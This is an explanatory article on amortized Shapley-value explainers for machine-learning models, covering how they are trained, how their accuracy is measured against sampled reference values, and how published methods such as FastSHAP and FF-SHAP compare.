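# Accuracy and failures of amortized Shapley explainers

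## What does an amortized Shapley explainer do?

An amortized Shapley explainer is a neural network that explains the predictions of another machine-learning model. It receives the same input as that model, for instance twelve facts about a person from which a classifier predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each fact, it returns a number that indicates how far the fact pushed that particular prediction up or down. The numbers approximate Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among contributors that Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953.

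Estimating Shapley values for a single prediction usually requires running the classifier hundreds or thousands of times with different input features hidden. An amortized explainer moves this computation into training, then produces all the values for a new input in one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output. It is "amortized" in the bookkeeping sense, because the computation done once in training is spread over many explanations. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version that several later systems copy or modify.

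### The Shapley value

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, picture a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. An employee's Shapley value is the amount by which profit rises when that employee walks in, averaged over every order in which the staff could arrive. To carry this over to a model, let the features be the employees and the model's output the profit. Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in a subset $S$ are available. The rule $v$ is the value function. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

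$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

The bracketed term is the change in value when feature $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $d!$ feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

The running example is a toy model, $f = x_1 x_2 + x_3$, with hidden features set to 0. The output to explain is 2, at the input (1, 1, 1). The model outputs 0 with no features revealed, or with only feature 1 or only feature 2. It outputs 1 with only feature 3 or with any two features, and 2 with all three. Feature 3 therefore adds 1 in every ordering. Feature 1 adds 1 if feature 2 is already revealed and 0 otherwise. Feature 2 comes before feature 1 in half of the orderings, so feature 1 gets 0.5, and by symmetry so does feature 2. The exact Shapley values are (0.5,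 0.5, 1). Any single ordering gives feature 1 either 0 or 1, so it can't give the exact value.

These values sum to 2, the difference between the output with everything revealed and the output with nothing revealed. Shapley values always satisfy $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, a property called efficiency. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that among attributions that add up feature by feature, only Shapley values combine efficiency with two other reasonable-looking requirements, that a missing feature gets no credit and that a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This uniqueness is a large part of why people accept the amount of computation Shapley values require.

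The formula requires $v$ on all $2^d$ subsets of the features, which means 8 subsets for the toy model, 4,096 for the twelve facts about a person, and about $10^{59}$ for an image cut into 196 patches. Computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general, as Chen and colleagues note, but it is easier for some model classes. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is just the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Deep networks have no such general shortcut, so their Shapley values are usually estimated by sampling.

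### Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling follows the definition directly. It draws a random ordering of the features, starts with all of them hidden, reveals them one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this with new orderings and averages the results. Each ordering takes $d+1$ model calls. In the toy model, the ordering 1, 2, 3 gives (0, 1, 1) and the ordering 2, 1, 3 gives (1, 0, 1). After $m$ orderings, the estimate for feature 1 is the fraction of them in which feature 2 came earlier, so its standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{m}$. A hundred orderings, or 400 model calls, give a standard error of 0.05, and halving it takes four times as many.

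*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes a scheme that pairs each ordering with its reverse, so that their errors tend to cancel. When features interact at most two at a time, one ordering and its reverse give the exact values, according to a result in *Shapley Values* (2025). The toy model meets this condition, but there is no reason to expect that a large image classifier does. In the toy model, the ordering 1, 2, 3 gives (0, 1, 1), its reverse gives (1, 0, 1), and the average is (0.5, 0.5, 1).

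KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, reaches the same target through regression. It approximates the value function by an additive one, in which every revealed feature contributes a fixed amount regardless of company, and takes those fixed amounts as the attributions. For this to yield Shapley values, the regression has to weight a subset $S$ by

$$\mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

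Very small and very large subsets get the most weight. With twelve features, a one-feature subset gets 252 times the weight of a six-feature subset. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the intercept to equal $v(\emptyset)$ and the coefficients to sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) describes a procedure that draws subsets at random with probability proportional to $\mu$, queries the model on each, and solves the least-squares problem under the sum constraint. With all six intermediate subsets of the toy model, which happen to have equal weight, the solution is exactly (0.5, 0.5, 1). These are the correct Shapley values, even though the fitted additive model misses the original by 0.5 on four of the six subsets because no additive model can reproduce a product.

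With a random sample of subsets, the regression coefficients only estimate the Shapley values. Covert and Lee proved that the estimates converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows, but could not prove that they are unbiased at a given sample size. In 250 repeated runs on one census prediction, nearly all the error was random rather than systematic. But the sample has to be large. For 196 features, the standard software draws 2,440 subsets by default (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Stochastic Amortization*). The whole regression must also be repeated for each new input.

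### What it means to hide a feature

Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so hidden features must be replaced with something. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call the value function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley attribution. The toy model illustrates this. If hidden features were set to 1 instead of 0, all three Shapley values would be zero for the same model and input, because hiding a feature of the input (1, 1, 1) would change nothing.

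Such a fixed stand-in is called a baseline. To avoid choosing one, researchers often average the model's output over many replacement values from the data. The marginal version draws the hidden features without regard to the visible ones, so it can produce combinations that no real person has, such as one person's weight with another's body mass index. The conditional version draws only replacements that are plausible given the visible features. The two agree when the features are independent and generally differ otherwise. Chen and colleagues cite a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave the index high importance because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. Whether this result is a flaw or a useful finding depends on the question being asked, since marginal values describe which inputs the model's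 formula uses, while conditional values describe what information it draws on. An amortized explainer estimates whichever version its makers trained it on, so calling it accurate means that it is accurate for that value function.

Conditional averages are hard to compute because few people in a dataset match a given person on even a handful of features. The usual remedy is a surrogate model, a second network that takes inputs with some features masked out and is trained to reproduce the original model's output on the complete input. Without the masked features, its best possible prediction is the average output given the visible ones, which is the conditional value function. Jethani and colleagues made the surrogate their default, partly for speed, since it needs one call where averaging over replacement values needs many.

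Using a surrogate adds a layer of approximation that is difficult to check. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true conditional averages except in very simple cases, such as synthetic Gaussian data. An explainer built on a surrogate learns the surrogate's Shapley values, so its explanations will misrepresent the original model wherever the surrogate does.

### Training, and what the theory promises

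There are two main ways to train the explainer. FastSHAP uses KernelSHAP's weighted least-squares loss. For each training input, it draws some random subsets of features, compares the value function on each subset with the sum of the network's attributions for the same features, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference. This doesn't require computing any Shapley values. Stochastic amortization, the method of Covert and colleagues, is ordinary regression on approximate labels. It computes a rough estimate for each training input, by KernelSHAP or permutation sampling, and trains the network to predict that estimate. Zhang, Tian and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar method, with their own sampling formula, in *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023). Both approaches are still used. *GRAIL* (2026), on time-series models, trains one explainer with the FastSHAP loss and another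 on computed attribution values. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) uses computed Shapley values to train an explainer for neural operators, which are networks whose inputs and outputs are whole functions.

Rough labels are enough to train the explainer. If each input's label comes from a single ordering, then for inputs near (1, 1, 1) in the toy model, the label for feature 1 is close to 0 about half the time and close to 1 the other half. A network that minimizes squared error settles near the mean, 0.5. It averages over many similar inputs instead of over many orderings of one input, as permutation sampling does. Covert and colleagues show that if the labels are right on average, the training objective has the same solution as it would with exact labels. Random noise slows training, but systematic bias in the labels is worse because more data will not remove it.

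Jethani and colleagues prove that the network that minimizes FastSHAP's loss outputs exact Shapley values "almost surely", meaning for all inputs from the training distribution except a set of probability zero. This holds because each input contributes its own KernelSHAP regression to the loss, each regression has the Shapley values as its only solution, and a sufficiently flexible network can solve all of them at once.

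The proof assumes unlimited data (or a large enough dataset), perfect optimization, a network expressive enough to contain the solution, and attributions that satisfy efficiency. In practice, training does not meet the first two conditions, and researchers can rarely verify the third. The image explainers in *FastSHAP* were trained on at most 50,000 images, and in one case on 9,469. Training stopped when the loss on held-out data stopped improving, which does not prove that it had reached the minimum. The explainers for tabular data had two or three layers of 128 units, and it is unknown whether that is expressive enough for a given model. The theorem also covers only the optimum. It does not quantify the error of a network that stops short of the optimum, and it does not apply to inputs outside the training distribution, so the accuracy of real explainers has to be measured.

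### The efficiency gap

Efficiency is the only condition that engineers can enforce exactly. A network's raw outputs may not sum to the right total, even when every training label does, because the network may not reproduce the labels perfectly. The efficiency gap is $v(N) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_i \hat\phi_i$, where $\hat\phi_i$ is the network's output for feature $i$. Additive efficient normalization closes this gap by adding $1/d$ of it to each of the $d$ attributions.

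Suppose an explainer outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.8) for the toy model. These attributions sum to 1.7, which is 0.3 short of 2, so the correction adds 0.1 to each and gives (0.7, 0.4, 0.9). Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never moves the attributions as a whole further from the true Shapley values, and brings them closer whenever the gap is not zero. (Their appendix prints the correction with a minus sign; the plus in the main text is right.) In the toy case, the squared distance from the true values (0.5, 0.5, 1) falls from 0.09 to 0.06. The guarantee does not extend to single features, and the error for feature 1 grows from 0.1 to 0.2. A gap of zero does not show that an explanation is accurate either, since the single-ordering answer (1, 0, 1) also sums to 2.

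Normalization improves accuracy more when it is used during training as well as afterward. On the census data, the average distance from long-run KernelSHAP values was 0.050 without normalization, 0.041 with normalization applied only to the finished network's outputs, and 0.023 with normalization in training as well. Jethani and colleagues used neither normalization nor a loss term penalizing the gap in their image explainers, because the explanations looked good enough without them, so those explainers did not enforce the theorem's efficiency condition.

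Normalization can require more than the claimed single forward pass. The term $v(\emptyset)$ is the same for every input, so it needs to be computed only once, but $v(N)$ changes with each input and requires a call to the explained model. Often that call has already been made to get the prediction being explained. With a surrogate, however, $v(N)$ is the surrogate's own output on the complete input, which the deployed model does not supply, so a corrected explanation takes two network passes, one through the explainer and one through the surrogate.

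## What should its output be compared with?

Researchers measure an explainer's accuracy by comparing its output with exact or nearly exact Shapley values. Computing these reference values is slow, so they do it for a small test set.

### Making the reference values

The most reliable comparison is with exact Shapley values, computed by evaluating the value function on every subset of features and applying the Shapley formula. This is easy for the twelve census features. A bank-marketing dataset with 17 features, which Jethani and colleagues also used, would take 131,072 evaluations per input. Their news dataset, with 60 features, would take about $10^{18}$, which is too many to run.

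Some types of model have their own, faster algorithms for computing Shapley values. According to Chen and colleagues, the only model-specific algorithms that are unbiased for baseline and marginal Shapley values are LinearSHAP, for linear models, and Interventional TreeSHAP, for decision trees and their ensembles. The algorithms they reviewed for deep networks are biased, which makes them poor references.

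For everything else, researchers run a sampled estimator for a very long time. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP to convergence on their tabular datasets, including the census data. They considered reference values infeasible for images and used insertion and deletion tests instead. Covert and colleagues later computed reference values for 100 images, using a million KernelSHAP subsets per image, about 400 times the software's default. This takes 100 million classifier calls, compared with fewer than 5 million to label all 9,469 of their training images with 512 subsets each. A hundred images are enough to estimate an average error but too few to find rare failures reliably. If an explainer fails badly on one image in a hundred, there is a 37% chance that a random test set of 100 would include none of those failures.

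The reference values also have to use the same value function that the explainer was trained on. If an explainer had perfectly learned the toy model's values with hidden features set to 0, it would appear to have a squared error of 1.5 when compared with the values for hidden features set to 1, which are all zero. More training or sampling would not reduce this error, because it comes from the difference between the two definitions. The definition also includes the scale of the model's output, so attributions that add up to a change in probability cannot be scored against attributions that add up to a change in log-odds.

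On the marketing data, Jethani and colleagues tested three value functions: a surrogate, marginal averages, and a baseline of feature means and modes. In each test, the explainer and the samplers used the same value function. The explainer kept its advantage over sampling in all three, so that advantage did not depend on the surrogate.

### Noise in the reference values

Sampled reference values contain random error, which makes an explainer look worse than it is. Write $\phi$ for the true Shapley values of one input, $\hat\phi$ for the explainer's output, and $r$ for a reference that is right on average and shares no random draws with the explainer's training. The difference $\hat\phi - r$ equals $(\hat\phi - \phi) - (r - \phi)$. Squaring it produces a cross term that averages to zero, which leaves

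$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - r\|^2 = \|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|r - \phi\|^2.$$

In words, the expected measured error is the true error plus the variance of the reference.

Suppose an explainer outputs (0.45, 0.55, 1) for the toy model. Its true squared error is 0.005. A permutation-sampling reference with $m$ orderings has a variance of $0.25/m$ for each of features 1 and 2 and none for feature 3, so the total is $0.5/m$. This variance adds to the measured error, which averages 0.055 with 10 orderings and 0.010 with 100, or eleven times and twice the true error.

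The extra term is the same for every explainer scored this way, so on average it doesn't change which one scores best, but it does make the relative difference between them look smaller. Two explainers with true errors of 0.005 and 0.010 would appear to have errors of 0.055 and 0.060 when compared with estimates from 10 orderings.

The independence condition matters when the competitor is a sampled estimate. In the toy model, an estimate from 10 orderings has an expected squared error of 0.05. Its measured error is 0.055 on average against an independent reference of 100 orderings, but 0.045 if those 100 include the estimate's own 10, because the estimate and the reference then share some random error.

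Covert and colleagues used a million subsets per image to compute their reference values, so noise in those values was a minor problem. Their explainers had about the same error as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 subsets. If KernelSHAP's variance is inversely proportional to the number of subsets, the reference values had 1% to 4% as much error as the explainers. References computed with the default 2,440 subsets would have had roughly 4 to 16 times as much error as the explainers, and most of the measured error would have been reference noise. Short runs are especially risky as references for text, where sampled estimates can change noticeably with the random seed.

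It is possible to remove the extra term without a longer run. Take two independent references, $r$ and $r'$, and multiply the two differences instead of squaring one:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[(\hat\phi - r)\cdot(\hat\phi - r')\bigr] = \|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2.$$

The dot means multiplying feature by feature and adding the results. The two references can be written as $r = \phi + \varepsilon$ and $r' = \phi + \varepsilon'$, where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are their random errors. The product then expands into the true squared error, two terms that each contain one of the errors, and $\varepsilon \cdot \varepsilon'$. All but the true squared error average to zero, and the last does so because the errors are independent. With a single reference, the last term would be $\varepsilon \cdot \varepsilon$, which averages to the reference variance instead of zero.

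Suppose a reference is equally likely to be (0.6, 0.4, 1) or (0.4, 0.6, 1). The explainer's squared distance from it is then 0.045 or 0.005, which averages to 0.025, five times the true error. With two references, the product is 0.045 if both are (0.6, 0.4, 1), 0.005 if both are (0.4, 0.6, 1), and −0.015 in each of the two mixed cases. These four values average to 0.005, which is the true error.

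As the mixed cases show, a single product can be negative, so the method is of little use for any one input. With two references of 10 orderings each, the product has a standard deviation of about 0.055 in the toy model, eleven times the error it estimates. Averaging over 1,000 similar inputs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.0017. The method removes only random error, so if both references are off in the same direction on average, the product estimates the distance to that wrong value. Permutation sampling avoids this problem because it is unbiased. KernelSHAP has a bias that shrinks as the sample grows, so it avoids the problem only approximately.

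### Noise and bias in the training labels

Similar arithmetic applies when sampled estimates serve as training labels. Let $L$ be the explainer's true squared error, averaged over inputs, and $\tilde L$ its average squared distance from the labels. Let $N$ be the variance of the labels and $B$ their squared bias, meaning the squared distance between the average label for an input and its true Shapley values, again averaged over inputs. Covert and colleagues prove that

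$$\left(\sqrt{\tilde L - N} - \sqrt{B}\right)^2 \le L \le \left(\sqrt{\tilde L - N} + \sqrt{B}\right)^2.$$

The quantity $\tilde L - N$ is the squared distance between the network's output and the average label. If the labels are unbiased, $B$ is zero and $L = \tilde L - N$. The network can average out the variance of its labels, but it learns their bias. If the labels are biased and the network learns the average label perfectly, $\tilde L - N$ is zero but the true error is $B$.

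Suppose each label for the toy input comes from a single ordering, and a faulty sampler puts feature 2 before feature 1 only 40% of the time. The average label is then (0.4, 0.6, 1), with a squared bias of 0.02 and a variance of 0.48, so a network that learns this average has a true error of 0.02 and a loss of 0.48 on its labels. With a correct sampler, the lowest possible loss is 0.5, but the network that reaches it has a true error of zero. The loss on the labels therefore can't show which network is more accurate. If the network with faulty labels stops slightly short of the optimum, with $\tilde L - N$ at 0.005, its true error can be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.045, according to the bound.

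Variance in the labels slows learning. For a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent, Covert and colleagues prove an upper bound on the remaining error. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of training steps and increases with the variance of the labels. They expect noisy labels to slow the training of neural networks too, but their proof doesn't cover neural networks.

Covert and colleagues tested biased labels in their image experiments. They used SGD-Shapley, a sampled estimator that solves the KernelSHAP regression by gradient steps instead of exactly, and whose bias earlier work had found to be non-negligible. SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error of the three estimators they tried. Yet explainers trained on its labels were less accurate than the labels themselves, whereas explainers trained on KernelSHAP or permutation-sampling labels were more accurate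 than the labels they were trained on. Covert and colleagues attribute this to the bias, but bias can't be the whole explanation. A network that had learned the average label perfectly would have a squared error of $B$, and the labels' own error is $B + N$, which is at least as large, so the network must also have failed to learn the average label accurately.

Biased references can hide this kind of failure. An explainer trained on SGD-Shapley labels and evaluated against SGD-Shapley estimates would score better by reproducing their bias.

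### Which measure of accuracy?

Besides squared error, Covert and colleagues compare explanations with their references using Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and sign agreement. Pearson correlation measures how well the two sets of attributions fit a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. Sign agreement is the share of attributions with the correct sign. Explanations can also be compared by top-k overlap, the share of the reference's k most important features that are also in the explainer's top k. This suits people who look only at the first few features.

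The measures can give conflicting results even with three features. This table shows the scores of three possible outputs for the toy model, whose true Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 1).

| Output | Squared error | Pearson | Spearman | Sign agreement | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.55, 1) | 0.005 | 0.985 | 0.866 | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 2) | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| (0.7, 0.7, 0.6) | 0.24 | −1 | −1 | 100% | 0% |

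Suppose the exact Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The output (1, 1, 2) doubles every attribution, and the mistake shows up only in the squared error. The output (0.7, 0.7, 0.6) has a much smaller squared error and sums to the correct total, but it ranks the most important feature last.

Spearman correlation is too strict in a different way. It drops to 0.866 for the nearly correct output (0.45, 0.55, 1) because the explainer ranks feature 2 slightly ahead of feature 1 when they are tied. An image cut into 196 patches may have many attributions close to zero, and their order counts as much as the order of the important ones. Sign agreement is also sensitive to small errors near zero. Top-k overlap avoids this problem by ignoring features below the cutoff, but it becomes unstable when attributions on either side of the cutoff are nearly equal.

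Noise in the reference also affects these measures, and it can't be subtracted as simply. For example, the perfect output (0.5, 0.5, 1) has a Spearman correlation of only 0.866 with the noisy reference (0.6, 0.4, 1).

Covert and colleagues also applied their method to two relatives of the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and LIME. For both, the trained explainer had a lower squared error than its noisy labels but ranked the features less accurately. The Banzhaf value averages a feature's contribution over all subsets with equal weight, rather than over orderings. LIME fits an additive model to the outputs on random subsets, as KernelSHAP does, but with different weights.

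The cause was that most images had very small Banzhaf and LIME attributions, and a few had much larger ones. Suppose that nine images out of ten have attribution vectors of length 0.1 and the tenth has one of length 1. A network that gets the tenth exactly right and outputs zero for the rest has 92% less squared error than one that outputs zero everywhere, but it loses the ranking on the other nine images. The correlations show this because Covert and colleagues compute them for each image separately and then average, so every image counts equally.

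For Banzhaf values, rescaling every label to length 1 made the explainer's rankings more accurate than the labels' rankings, but made its squared error higher than the labels' error. For LIME, the rankings improved modestly, mainly when the labels were noisy. Rescaling also introduces some bias, because the correct length is unknown and has to come from the noisy label itself.

Shapley values did not need this correction. Covert and colleagues attribute this partly to efficiency, which fixes the sum of the Shapley values for each input. Banzhaf values and LIME depend mostly on subsets with about half the patches visible, where the classifier is often already certain and one more patch changes little. But efficiency only fixes the sum for each input separately, so if a model's outputs differ by orders of magnitude between inputs, as predicted prices might, its Shapley values could have the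 same problem.

### Errors in the value function

All of these measures compare the explainer with the Shapley values of the value function it learned from. They can't reveal whether that value function is itself accurate. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, analyze this other source of error. They take the conditional value function $v$ as the target. In practice researchers have an estimate $\hat v_n$ based on $n$ rows of data. Let $\hat v_\infty$ be what the same method would give with unlimited data. The explainer's total error is then

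$$\hat\phi - \phi(v) = \bigl[\hat\phi - \phi(\hat v_n)\bigr] + \bigl[\phi(\hat v_n) - \phi(\hat v_\infty)\bigr] + \bigl[\phi(\hat v_\infty) - \phi(v)\bigr].$$

The first bracket is estimation error. Comparing the output with reference values measures only this part. Zhao and colleagues call the second bracket "observation bias", which comes from having too little data, and the third "structural bias", which comes from wrong assumptions. Simpler assumptions need less data, so reducing one bias often increases the other.

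Their example of observation bias uses the model $f = 10x_2$ with two independent features and a dataset of 100 rows. One row is (5, 1), and no other row has $x_1 = 5$. A simple method estimates the average output given $x_1 = 5$ by averaging over the matching rows. The only match is the row itself, so the estimate is 10 when the true average is 0. Feature 1 then gets a Shapley value of 5, although the model ignores it. Enumerating all four feature subsets gives exactly this value, so an explainer that reproduced it would have zero error when measured against full enumeration.

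The example of structural bias uses two features that carry the same information, with $x_1 = 2x_2$. The models $10x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 19x_2$ then always give the same output. At the input (2, 1) that output is 21. If the features average zero, a method that treats them as independent splits it as (20, 1) for the first model and (2, 19) for the second, while the conditional value function gives each feature 10.5 in both cases. The split (20, 1) is an error only when compared with the conditional values, since it exactly matches the marginal Shapley values for the first model.

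*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* tests explanations of tree-based models on census data and hourly bike rentals. A classifier trained to recognize unrealistic inputs flagged 45% of the census inputs produced by marginal replacement and 76% of those produced using a fixed baseline. Two features in the census data contain the same information on different scales. The baseline and marginal methods gave all the credit to one of them, while a surrogate gave some to both, though not equally.

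Surrogates had more observation bias than the other methods, especially on the census data. The experiment also added a pure noise feature that took unusual values in about one in a thousand rows. Even with the whole training set, the surrogate gave this feature high importance when it took one of those values. Reference values computed from that surrogate would contain the same mistake, so they could not reveal it.

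### The model or the world?

In most of this work, the goal is to explain a fitted model. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, instead aim to estimate the Shapley values of the true relationship between the features and the outcome. By this standard, an explainer that reproduces its model's Shapley values exactly can still be wrong if the model misrepresents that relationship.

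People commonly rank features by their average absolute or average squared Shapley value across a population. One paper constructs confidence intervals for these averages. The obvious method, averaging the absolute values or squares of each person's estimated Shapley value, carries estimation errors into the average. For example, if a true value is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.55, the square is 0.3025 instead of 0.25.

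For squares, their correction adds $2\hat\phi(\psi - \hat\phi)$, where $\psi$ is a noisy calculation of the same Shapley value that fills in hidden features from one random row of data. If $\psi$ is right on average, the corrected square averages 0.2475, so the error falls from 0.0525 to 0.0025. In general, an error of $e$ in the estimate shifts the corrected result by only $e^2$. A further term corrects for errors in the estimated relationship between features and outcome. With both corrections, and some conditions on the other estimated quantities, the intervals are valid if the error in the Shapley estimates shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of rows $n$ grows. Without the corrections, the error would have to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which is generally impossible. Absolute values require extra smoothing because they have a sharp corner at zero.

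Whitehouse and colleagues also give a training loss, with a similar correction, for a function that predicts Shapley values directly from the input. This function is an amortized explainer for the data rather than for a model. Their intervals cover population averages, so they don't give error bars for the explanation of a single prediction. An earlier method by Miftachov and colleagues gives intervals for single inputs, but it converges more slowly and assumes that Shapley values vary smoothly with the input.

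## How close does it come to sampled estimates on ordinary inputs?

A squared error of 0.005 is easier to interpret when converted into the number of model calls a sampler needs to match the accuracy of one forward pass of the explainer.

The toy explainer that outputs (0.45, 0.55, 1) has a squared error of 0.005. Plain permutation sampling needs 100 orderings, or 400 model calls, to reach the same expected squared error. Sampling each ordering together with its reverse needs at most eight calls, because one such pair gives the exact values for this model. The number of calls needed to match an explainer therefore depends on the sampler as much as on the explainer. Published estimates of this number also compare average errors, so the explainer can do much worse than the sampler on a particular input.

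### Tabular data

In 2021, Jethani and colleagues compared FastSHAP with four samplers on the census data (12 features), the news data (60) and a set of company records labelled by whether the company went bankrupt (96). They explained tree ensembles on the census and bankruptcy data and a neural network on the news data. Every method used a surrogate as its value function, and the researchers ran KernelSHAP to convergence to get reference values. The table shows how many model calls each sampler needed to get as close to the reference values as FastSHAP did. The ranges cover the three datasets.

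| Sampler | Model calls needed to match FastSHAP |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP, each subset paired with its complement | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling, each ordering paired with its reverse | 200–500 |

On the bank-marketing data, the samplers needed at least 200 calls and sometimes nearly 1,000, depending on the sampler and the value function. Across all four datasets, Jethani and colleagues put FastSHAP's advantage at 600 times or more over KernelSHAP and 200 times or more over the best sampler. The lower figure is fairer, since someone who cares about speed would not choose the slowest sampler. Both ratios also count an explanation as a single pass, but these explainers need a second pass for additive efficient normalization, and counting it would halve the advantage.

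One ordering of the 12 census features takes 13 calls, so 200 to 500 calls cover about 15 to 38 orderings. On the bankruptcy data, one ordering takes 97 calls, so the same number of calls covers only two to five. FastSHAP was therefore about as accurate on the bankruptcy data as a quick sampled estimate that was far from converged. For the census data, 4,096 calls are enough to compute the exact values, and KernelSHAP's 1,200 to 2,000 calls are already 29% to 49% of that number.

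The explainer's absolute errors were small, adding up to 0.086 per prediction on the census data and 0.244 on the bankruptcy data. Because the surrogate outputs probabilities, these totals average about 0.7 and 0.25 percentage points per feature. But the bankruptcy data has 96 features, so many of the true attributions are probably no larger than the average error. The explainers came closer to the reference when Jethani and colleagues drew more subsets for each training input, and closer still when they paired each subset with its complement.

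### Images

The highest exchange rate comes from the image experiments of Covert and colleagues in 2024. They explained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on photographs from ten classes. Each photograph had 196 patches. They hid patches by setting them to zero, and had fine-tuned the classifier on randomly masked images so that it could handle missing patches. The explainer started from the classifier's weights, with one extra attention layer and three fully connected layers on top.

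Each of the 9,469 training images had one KernelSHAP estimate as its label. With 512 subsets per label, the explainer had about the same squared error as KernelSHAP with 20,000 subsets, which is roughly 40 times the number used per label and eight times the software's default. Labels computed from more subsets produced better explainers.

The 20,000 figure probably does not apply to new images. Covert and colleagues report results on unseen images separately, which suggests that the main comparison used training images, whose noisy labels the network had already seen. That is the right test for someone who wants to explain an existing collection of images. Covert and colleagues compared the explainer with KernelSHAP at equal compute per image, using training sets of different sizes. On training images, the explainer had the lower error at every size from 250 images upward. On unseen images,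 its advantage remained significant for most sizes, but they did not express it as a number of subsets.

The explainer's advantage also depends on having labels with little bias. Covert and colleagues tuned the biased sampler SGD-Shapley by adjusting its learning rate, averaging its successive solutions and pairing each subset with its complement, but explainers trained on its labels were still less accurate than the labels themselves on all four measures. Running the sampler on each image would have been simpler and more accurate. SGD-Shapley often had the lowest squared error of the three samplers, so a sampler's error on single inputs is a poor guide to choosing a label source.

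Covert and colleagues also trained a FastSHAP explainer with the same architecture, using 32 subsets per training step, and compared it with explainers trained on permutation-sampling labels. At equal total compute, the two methods had similar errors, though FastSHAP was slightly more accurate at the largest budget. Both were much more accurate than KernelSHAP run separately on each image.

### Does the training method matter?

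Zhang and colleagues found a similar tie on tabular data. Their method, SimSHAP, computes fresh labels at each training step, using 64 subsets per label on the census, news and bankruptcy datasets. On all three, SimSHAP's estimates were about as far from converged KernelSHAP values as FastSHAP's were.

These ties are less surprising than they look, because the two losses are closely related. Zhang and colleagues show that FastSHAP's loss is also a squared distance from the Shapley values, with the errors weighted differently. If the attributions satisfy efficiency, even that difference disappears. Write $e = \hat\phi - \phi$ for the explainer's error on one input. FastSHAP's loss then exceeds its minimum by

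$$\sum_{S} \mu(S)\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} e_i\Bigr)^2 = \frac{d-1}{d}\,\|e\|^2,$$

where the sum on the left covers all subsets except the empty and full ones, and $\mu$ is the KernelSHAP weight. The equality holds because the errors sum to zero under efficiency and because $\mu$ depends only on the size of the subset. In the toy model, all six subsets have a weight of 1/3. The output (0.7, 0.7, 0.6) has errors of (0.2, 0.2, −0.4) and a squared error of 0.24, and its excess loss is 0.16, which is two-thirds of 0.24. Minimizing FastSHAP's loss is therefore the same as minimizing ordinary squared error. What remains is the random noise in the training steps, which can still make one method learn faster than the other.

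A different loss can produce a different explainer, however. Alkhatib and Boström, in *Fast Approximation of Shapley Values with Limited Data*, make three changes to FastSHAP and call the result FF-SHAP. They train on converged KernelSHAP values instead of random subsets, give the explainer the model's prediction as an additional input, and replace squared error with a loss based on cosine similarity:

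$$1 - \frac{\hat\phi \cdot \phi}{\|\hat\phi\|\,\|\phi\|}.$$

This loss depends only on the direction of the attribution vector. Alkhatib and Boström explained tree ensembles on ten public datasets and measured the Spearman correlation between each method's attributions and converged KernelSHAP values on test data. FF-SHAP scored higher than FastSHAP on all ten. The table shows five of the datasets and the average over all ten, and includes a version of FF-SHAP that keeps squared error as its loss.

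| Dataset | FastSHAP | FF-SHAP, squared error | FF-SHAP, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Ailerons | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Electricity | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Churn | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| PC2 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| MC1 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Average of all ten | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

On MC1, converged labels with squared error barely improved on FastSHAP, while the same labels with the cosine loss raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.72. This looks like the problem Covert and colleagues had with Banzhaf values. The cosine loss gives every input the same weight, much as their rescaled labels did. Adding the model's prediction as an input helped much less. Its largest effect was to raise the correlation from 0.68 to 0.70 on the electricity data.

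The cosine loss ignores the size of the attributions. For the toy model, (0.5, 0.5, 1) and (1, 1, 2) both have a loss of zero. A user who needs attributions in the units of the model's output could multiply them by the factor that makes them sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, which here turns (1, 1, 2) into the correct values. This rescaling is unreliable when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel, because their sum is then close to zero and a small error in it changes the factor greatly.

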